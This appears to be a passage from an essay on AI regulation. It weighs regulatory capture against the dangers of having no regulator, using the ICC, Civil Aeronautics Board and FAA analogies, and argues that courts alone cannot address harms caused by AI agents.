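The life-cycle theory is about agencies that serve their industries, and it explains little about governments that misuse their agencies. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 under standards that outsiders could not read. A government with a permanent power to block releases could demand special access for its security services, or punish a company whose chatbot criticised the president. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a power to halt, which would increase this danger if a politician controlled it. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce the danger. A body that only tests and publishes is safer in this respect, which is a reason to keep testing separate from licensing even where a regulator exists.

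### Capture as a reason to have no regulator

Warnings about capture can also serve as an excuse for having no regulator. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, uses capture and ossification to argue against new laws for AI. On this view, large technology companies would shape the rules, the rules would soon be out of date, and judges can handle most harms with the existing law of fraud, contracts and negligence. A company that wants to avoid regulation can make the same argument, and the history of the ICC supports it.

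The Civil Aeronautics Board kept new airlines out from the start, and an AI licence that only the largest companies could afford might keep out smaller AI companies. But regulators' flaws have to be weighed against what would happen without them, which in AI largely means companies deciding for themselves whether their models are safe. Carpenter and Moss suspected that most capture is weak, meaning that the public is still better off with the regulator than without it. The FAA let Boeing check too much of its own work, but few people would prefer to fly in uncertified aircraft.

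Relying on the courts does not solve the information problem either. Someone harmed by an AI agent would have to prove what the agent did and what its developer knew, and most of that evidence would be in the developer's files.
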